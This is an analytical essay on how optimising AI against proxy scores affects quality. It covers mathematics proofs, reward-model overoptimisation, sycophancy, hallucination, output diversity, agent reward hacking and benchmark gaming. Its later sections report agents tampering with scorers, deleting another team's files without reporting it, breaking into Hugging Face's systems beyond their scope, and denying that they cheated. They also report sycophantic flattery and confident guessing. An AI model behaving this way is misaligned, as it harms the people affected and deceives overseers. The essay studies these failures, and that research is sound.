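Careless work is much older than performance targets. A landlord who fits the cheapest door handles does so because he doesn't care about handles, not because he is pursuing a proxy for good ones. If AI displaces craft mainly because the people in charge are indifferent to it, critics who blame measurement are wrong about the cause, even where they are right about the loss. The remedies differ too. A support desk manager who cares about callers but sees only ticket counts will probably change course when someone shows her how many faults came back, whereas an indifferent manager will ignore the figures. Only value capture clearly needs a metric, since it begins with a person who did care. In other cases, a number mostly makes indifference easier by giving a manager something to cite against a colleague who thinks the work is getting worse.

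It also matters who benefits from efficiency. Morris's firm sold handmade furnishings that most workers could not afford, while factories gave ordinary households cheap glasses and chairs. For people who could not otherwise have had such things, cheapness is a benefit in itself. The money and hours saved are real, but the output in an efficiency figure may be a proxy.

Suppose human support agents cost £6 a ticket and permanently fix nine in ten faults, while an AI system costs 50p a ticket and permanently fixes six in ten. Each lasting repair then costs £6.67 with human agents and 83p with the AI system. The AI system is still cheaper by this measure, but it leaves four in ten callers with a broken product. If the support desk then passed those callers to human agents, who fixed nine in ten of their faults too, it would fix 96% of all faults at £2.90 a caller, which is better and cheaper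 than using human agents alone. The desk could do this only if it tracked whose faults came back, which a count of closed tickets doesn't show.

In many trades there was little craft left for AI to displace. Call centres had scripts and time limits long before they had chatbots. Where agents must end every call within six minutes, a system that never hurries anyone might improve the very quality critics expect it to destroy. AI could even restore some craft, as Morris hoped machines would, by taking over the tedious part of a job and leaving the rest to people. The critics' argument is therefore most plausible where craft had survived until AI arrived.

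Even if the product is just as good, the maker loses something, and that loss counts whether or not customers notice it. But this is a different complaint from the claim that a service got worse, and it gives customers little reason to pay more. The loss may also be smaller than it looks. Computers have outplayed the best humans at chess for decades, and people still play one another and get MacIntyre's internal goods from it. Paid work is less secure, since few employers will pay for it merely because someone finds it rewarding. The maker's skill may also matter to customers in the long run, if people who lack it cannot tell good output from bad. This is one reason to run trials on whether people who work with AI lose their skills.

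### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians still had their craft when AI arrived, and AI has since enormously increased the countable output of their field. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier.

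The medallists object to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can produce the solution without anyone going through that process. Even if nobody cheated and every proof was correct, this would be a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, because someone has found a way to raise the measure without advancing the goal.

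The proxy has certainly risen. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models solved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem. In early December djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

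Leech and colleagues describe most of the October results as general proofs, which settle whether a statement holds in every case, and only 21% as counterexamples. A single counterexample can settle a question without explaining much, so a higher share of them might have suggested that the machines had solved the problems with the least to teach.

It is much less clear whether understanding has fallen. The declaration does not measure it, and mainly warns about what mass production "could" do. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) explains in more detail how the harm might come about. He argues that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that they often produce "math slop", which may be correct and contain new ideas but is miserable to read. Mathematicians get less credit for polishing someone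 else's discovery than for making one, so the slop may stay as it is. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, which probably made the others harder to understand.

Cohn's own example of a proof that few people can use was written by a person, Shinichi Mochizuki. He published what he says is a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, but other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully. Even if the proof is valid, Cohn writes, it has not had the impact one would hope for. AI might produce many more such proofs. The share of proved theorems that people understand would then fall, but no one would understand less than before.

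Understanding would fall only if people stopped doing something that taught them. The medallists fear this for students, who learn by working on problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who declined to sign their letter, agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, starting with cubes. He failed, but he discovered difference sequences (the gaps between successive numbers in a list, then the gaps between the gaps) and understood them far better when he met them again in class. He didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. A solved problem can therefore still teach someone who doesn't look up the answer. An ambitious doctoral student has less reason to work on one, since universities give degrees and jobs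 for new results. djbinder makes a related point that Go professionals can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved.

Gowers declined to sign mainly because he rejects the claim that problems are only a proxy. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. For someone at the first end, AI has reached the goal, and that person has lost the chance to get there first. Measuring understanding would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

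Universities had also been rewarding the proxy for decades. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan points out that departments count papers and citations, and finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, reaches a similar view from a thought experiment. A computer could list every theorem that follows from the standard axioms, and nobody would think it had finished mathematics, so proving theorems always captured only part of what mathematicians value. Litt doubts that restraint by the AI companies would solve the problem, because he thinks the technology itself causes it. That weakens the case for blaming the companies' benchmark-chasing in particular. If existing models can produce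 fairly good results for a few dollars, the old link between proof and understanding would have broken even if no company had competed for famous problems.

Other replies accept the loss and expect the gains to outweigh it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose response Proofs and Prompts published alongside Doğan's, notes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The economist Tyler Cowen expects fewer economists to carry their discipline's main ideas in their heads, which he finds disturbing. Even so, Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, predicts enormous benefits to economics, most of which today's economists cannot foresee. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares the loss the medallists fear to the end of browsing in libraries, where people looking for one book used to find a better one beside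 it. The comparison is apt, but it supports the medallists' worry as much as it eases it, because browsing was a real benefit that lending figures did not record, and readers mostly gave it up without deciding to.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thinks the practical benefits depend on understanding. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new and sometimes useful things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI models too.

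OpenAI has since changed how it releases results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced three more discoveries on 26 October, calls the manuscripts "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to understand each result and advise on how to release it. This resembles the split job that Holmström and Milgrom considered. It may work, since digesting a finished proof is a way of engaging with the ideas, and Cohn thinks nobody learns deeply without engaging with them. But mathematicians get less credit for the shepherds' part of the job, and splitting the job does not change that.

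Mathematicians can change the measure themselves. The Princeton mathematician and computer scientist Mark Braverman observes that proving a hard theorem used to more or less settle whether the work mattered, and that proofs that are easy to produce have broken this link. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he tells colleagues to be comfortable with moving the goalposts. He writes that nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold if someone discovered alchemy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on replacing the proxy at intervals supports him. Litt warns against choosing new targets merely because current models are bad at them. Models improve faster than universities rewrite their hiring rules, so targets that look safe today, such as exposition and theory-building, may not stay safe.

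## Experiments on training models against a score

The medallists' fear is hard to test because nobody measured how well mathematicians understood their field before AI began solving its problems. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the goal themselves, score every answer by both the proxy and the goal, and see whether raising the proxy score lowers the goal score.

### Over-optimising a reward model

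*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which was run at OpenAI. The researchers needed far more human ratings than they could afford, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

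The experimenters applied optimisation pressure in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a request and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more pressure. To put the pressure on a common scale, they measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's original behaviour, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence.

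If the starting model's average gold score is set at zero, the gold score under best-of-n closely follows

d(α − βd),

where α is the rate at which quality improves at first and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1. The gold score is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and is back to zero at d = 10, although the proxy score has risen the whole way. Beyond that point, the optimised answers are worse than the ones the model gave before anyone optimised it.

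These values are only illustrative. With them, reaching the peak would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They fitted the formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d, so the decline is more gradual.

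Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, halving β to 0.05 would move the peak to d = 10 and double the best gold score to 5. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

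Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping. Random error that is thin-tailed and unrelated to quality could not explain the fall.

The experiment meets all four conditions of the test, including the one about cause, because it compares the model with itself under less pressure. But the quality that fell was itself a model's score. The experiment shows how a small reward model departs from a larger one of the same design, but not how far the larger one departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which could make the real loss greater than the one they measured.

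Developers can also train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, still followed the same kind of curve as under reinforcement learning. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

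Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale to find out how much the amount of rating data matters. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of selection. This ceiling rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their formula, doubling the ceiling requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, but they have not tested it with human raters.

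Their formula also gives developers a rule for when to stop optimising, because the divergence that a reward model can support grows with log M. Other remedies change the score. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 that reduces over-optimisation by combining several reward models, or by lowering an answer's score when the reward model has little evidence about it. A developer who knows about the peak can therefore avoid most of the harm, but can't easily build a proxy good enough to withstand much stronger optimisation.

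### Candour

A gold score is a single number, so it can't show which qualities got worse. Other researchers have looked for declines in particular qualities, beginning with candour. People tend to like being agreed with, so training a model on their ratings could make it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests.

Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of task. For example, the assistants praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. Sharma and colleagues also examined existing human ratings and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both raters and reward models sometimes preferred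 a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Some forms of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning, but the model they tracked was already sycophantic when this training began, so ratings were not the only cause.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when a user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total, those who received sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who chose between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions by ratings or return visits would have picked the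 one that served users worse. A similar problem lay behind the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Training a model to be friendlier can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models to give warmer answers. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included factual and medical questions, and the models endorsed more of their users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the decline. Training the same models to be colder did not cause a similar decline, which suggests that the warmth caused it rather than the extra training.

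Sycophancy persists. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, lists a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model from November 2026. A rate for one finished model can't show whether training on ratings raised or lowered it. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model at several stages of training, as Sharma and colleagues did.

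### Admitting uncertainty

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring. The paper argues that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after training that should have reduced them.

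Kalai and colleagues also reviewed the benchmarks on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give none, including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.

OpenAI illustrated the effect on rankings by comparing two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. One, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that scoring made o4-mini guess.

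An experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about the cause. Training models by reinforcement learning on a right-or-wrong score made their stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. When the researchers added a penalty for the gap between stated confidence and the actual result, confidence became a better guide and accuracy did not fall.

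Candour about uncertainty therefore declined because the score did not reward it. Unlike the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it did not compete with accuracy for scarce resources, which makes it relatively easy to restore. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model in advance how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. If it loses three points, for instance, guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 75% sure. Benchmark designers could adopt this rule without collecting new questions, but developers whose models do well by guessing have little reason to ask for it.

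### Variety

Raters usually judge one answer, or one pair of answers, at a time. Even careful raters can't tell from this whether a model would give the next hundred users the same answer, so the score doesn't measure how varied the model's answers are.

Raters may also push against it. Zhang, Yu, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to prefer the more typical answer, meaning the one to which a model trained only to predict text gave a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues represent this preference by adding α log π(y) to the reward, where π(y) is the original probability of answer y and α is the strength of the bias. If β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model, then among equally good answers the best policy is to give each one a probability proportional to

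π(y)^(1 + α/β).

For example, suppose a model originally gives one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 5, and training shifts the split to 88% and 12%. The raters' slight preference for familiar text makes one joke dominate, even though none of them thought the other was worse.

Kirk, Mediratta, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human ratings. The models handled unfamiliar requests better after this training than after learning only to imitate human examples, but their answers became substantially less varied. This is fairly clear displacement, although many users would accept the loss of variety, since someone who wants one good summary is no worse off if everyone else gets a similar one.

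Some of the lost variety could also be recovered. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with the probability of each, instead of a single answer, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The training had evidently made less typical answers rarer without erasing them. But most users ask for only one answer, so they don't get this extra variety.

Switching to another company's model may not give users much more variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a wide range of models open-ended requests like those real users make. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Training on human ratings may partly explain the similarity, but developers also train on much of the same text, and sometimes on output from one another's models. The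 similarity is therefore weaker evidence about optimisation than the before-and-after comparison by Kirk and colleagues.

### How often agents cheat

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often with tools and access to files, so it has more ways to raise a score than a chatbot does. In December 2026 Gray Swan published how often 20 models engaged in "reward hacking", its term for cheating to complete a task. The test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026), uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and did not report it.

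| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences in these rates mean little, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 1% and 63% is far too large to be due to chance.

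Leading developers routinely use reinforcement learning against scores, so a spread this wide is strong evidence that such training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Rates also differ between models from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model that Gray Swan tested cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures don't show what the developers with low rates did differently. Those developers may have written scoring checks that are harder to fool, or trained their models specifically not to cheat. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't easily train on them, but a model that recognises a test may still behave better in it than in real use. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

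In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This is compatible with Gray Swan's low rates, because a model counts as having cheated even if it did so in only one run out of a hundred.

How often agents cheat also depends on what they see other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, and were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. This rose to 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, while 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had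 rejected a teammate's attempt. The effect carried over to a fresh problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

A company that runs hundreds of agents together therefore can't assume that they will cheat as rarely as a single agent does in a test, and it can't easily count how often they cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, so it plants loopholes in the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent uses one. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts of cheating in agent evaluations show what its tools detected and may miss cases.

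### Acemoglu's "distorted intelligence"

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, published in October 2026, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that leading models are prone to cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy because developers use reinforcement learning to raise narrow measures such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores. He says the problem is "distorted intelligence", not that the models are too advanced, and compares them to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes.

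His main example is from July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning log that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Acemoglu also proposes a deeper cause. Instead of building a separate model or application for each field, developers repeatedly retrain the whole of one general model, for example on coding and then on legal work or mathematics. He suspects that each round fits the model too closely to its latest measure and distorts its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee, but says the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to know for sure.

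The experiments support much of his claim about narrow measures. Cheng and colleagues showed that user approval can favour answers that serve users worse, and Damani and colleagues showed that training on a right-or-wrong score makes a model's confidence less reliable. Vaid's agents copied their peers much as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. But the harm varies with the measure and with how hard developers optimise for it. Moderate optimisation against an imperfect score improved the answers in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

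Evidence for the suspicion is more mixed. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm made more factual errors, the kind of side effect Acemoglu has in mind. Faisal also reports that, in research Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2025 that this spread largely disappeared when the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable. A distortion in one area can evidently spread to others, but whether it does depends on training details that developers can change.

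Gray Swan's results are harder to reconcile with the suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models for a wide range of tasks, and the seven models that cheated least were all theirs. If every round of training added to the distortion, Opus 5.5 should have cheated more than Opus 5, but it cheated less. Acemoglu could reply that developers now measure cheating and so have reduced it, while less visible distortions have grown. To test that reply, researchers would need to train one copy of a model in a single field and another in many, then compare them on qualities that were not scored in either copy's training.

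Acemoglu recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models that stay within clearly defined fields. Measures that are harder to game should reduce the kind of cheating Gray Swan counts. Making measures simpler may not help, because a simple measure usually leaves more out. Free disk space is a very simple measure, and the agent that deleted another team's files did increase it. Confining that agent to its own field would not have prevented the deletion, since its job was to clear the shared store.

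## Benchmark scores compared with expert judgement

Gao and colleagues used a second model in place of human judgement. Other researchers have asked experts to judge the quality of work that an automatic check had already graded. The clearest evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests can grade thousands of attempts with little effort but don't measure whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code.

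### Code that passes its tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a small comparison of this kind in 2025. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent's code passed all of the original developer's tests 38% of the time, without the agent seeing the tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none was ready to be added to the project's main code.

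Only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which such projects expect with any new code. Three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other faults, such as being hard to read or maintain. One did not do its job properly despite passing. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four changes, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The 11 changes that failed the tests had missing documentation and untidy code about as often, so in this small sample passing the tests showed that the code probably worked, but little else about its quality.

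The reviewers compared the agent's changes with the human-written ones to estimate how long repairs would take. They did not grade the human-written changes, so we don't know how many of those they would have rejected. The reviewers also did not run the two projects, which are mature and have exacting standards.

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study that fixed both problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 real Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests mark it as a pass or a fail. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers which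 were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the same project had previously accepted all of them, so expert judgement is evidently noisy too. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even though this adjustment raised the models' scores, they averaged 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

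The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others altered unrelated code and broke it, which was the closest category to a complaint about scope. Others did not properly fix the problem, although the tests were meant to catch this. METR had asked the maintainers not to penalise changes for missing tests, which probably made the models look better than they would have in practice.

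In another respect, the comparison disadvantaged the models, because each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The rejections may help explain why experienced developers in an earlier METR trial took about 20% longer with AI tools, although METR (2026) calls its newer data on speed unreliable.

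A gap between test results and maintainers' judgements shows that the tests are an incomplete proxy for quality. Displacement would require the quality that maintainers judge to fall, or at least stall, as test scores rise. METR's figures allow a rough check of this. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated each model's horizon twice, once using the tests to determine success and once using the maintainers' judgements.

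| Model, by release date | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

In the middle three rows, the horizon rises by one measure and falls by the other, as the critics would predict. But those models come from two companies, the newest model in the study has the longest horizon by both measures, and METR warns against reading a trend into estimates this noisy. Acceptance rates also improved more slowly than test scores, by about 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores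 improved faster than the test scores.

Claude Opus 4 won hardly any more acceptances than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejections were for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, even though the tests did not reward it. Either Anthropic also trained for code quality, or skill at writing working code partly carries over to it. This is evidence that higher test scores did not come at the expense of code quality in this series of models.

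GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on the tests, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A company that chose between the two by test results would have picked GPT-5, whose code its staff were more likely to send back.

### How a benchmark becomes a target

Companies announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, so they have reason to raise those scores in any way that works. One way is to train models on similar tasks or on the benchmark's own questions. Developers may train on the benchmark's questions by accident, because the questions and answers are often on the web.

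SWE-bench Verified seems to be an example of this. In February 2026, when the best models were scoring near 80%, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, whose main argument is that human-level general AI is impossible, recounts the audit behind this decision. Leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), which make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

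Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different change that works just as well. METR looked for the same error and found it in only one of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had picked out problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely. The surest way to pass a test that rejects correct solutions is to have seen the expected solution, so the last few points on such a benchmark may reflect memory more than skill.

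Memorised answers are difficult to detect. One method hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Some commercial models could, which suggests they had memorised the question, since understanding the subject would hardly help a model guess a wrong answer that the question's writer had invented. The paper reporting this result also cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. Testing models on new questions helps, but the scores are rarely directly comparable with those on the old ones. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which was built to limit memorisation, while comparable models scored over 70% on its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, but the new tasks were also longer and harder.

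Companies can also report selectively and tune their models to the people who rate them. Selective reporting has been documented on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a request and choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good variants, and random error in their ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points, publishing only the highest rating will gain it about 15 points on average without any improvement in the model. This is a deliberate use of the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

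Singh and colleagues also found that the leaderboard showed users companies' closed models more often than openly available ones, and removed fewer of them. This gave the companies more data on what the site's users ask for and like, which they could fit their models to. Singh and colleagues concluded that developers were overfitting to the Arena instead of improving general quality. Their findings are good evidence of gaming, and buyers who trusted the rankings were misled. Whether users also got worse answers depends on what the raters liked. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred sycophantic answers that served them badly, which gives some reason to think that users sometimes got worse answers.

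Schools and companies have long gamed measures. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI is more exposed to such gaming. To teach to the test, teachers have to understand the test, work out how to prepare pupils and carry out the plan. They may do this badly, and people often ignore even obvious ways to raise a score. In AI, the essay argues, "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it", because benchmarks feed directly into the reward that training maximises. The people who evaluate AI also work under the same competitive pressures as the people who build it, so the measurements are never fully independent.

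The argument about adaptation fits reinforcement learning against an automatic score, where no person has to decide to cheat. It fits public benchmarks less well, because running a finished model on a benchmark does not normally change the model. People decide whether to train on similar tasks, which variant to submit and which results to publish, and they can stop, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. It can also be useful that models adapt easily to a score. Damani and colleagues' models improved when the scoring improved, whereas a better exam might take years to change what teachers do.

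### Whether the gap is growing

Much work has no automatic test, and researchers disagree about how quickly AI is improving at it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. On tasks with checkable answers, the length of task that the best models can complete is still growing exponentially. The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

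Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that are harder to score. In one, METR's researchers graded new tests of AI systems that models had designed. Models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

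Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and do not dismiss the gains on verifiable tasks, but they doubt whether we can infer much from those gains about open-ended tasks. In the first results from their own evaluations, AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is good evidence of a chasm, but one round of reviews can't show that it is growing. They plan to repeat the exercise with newer models.

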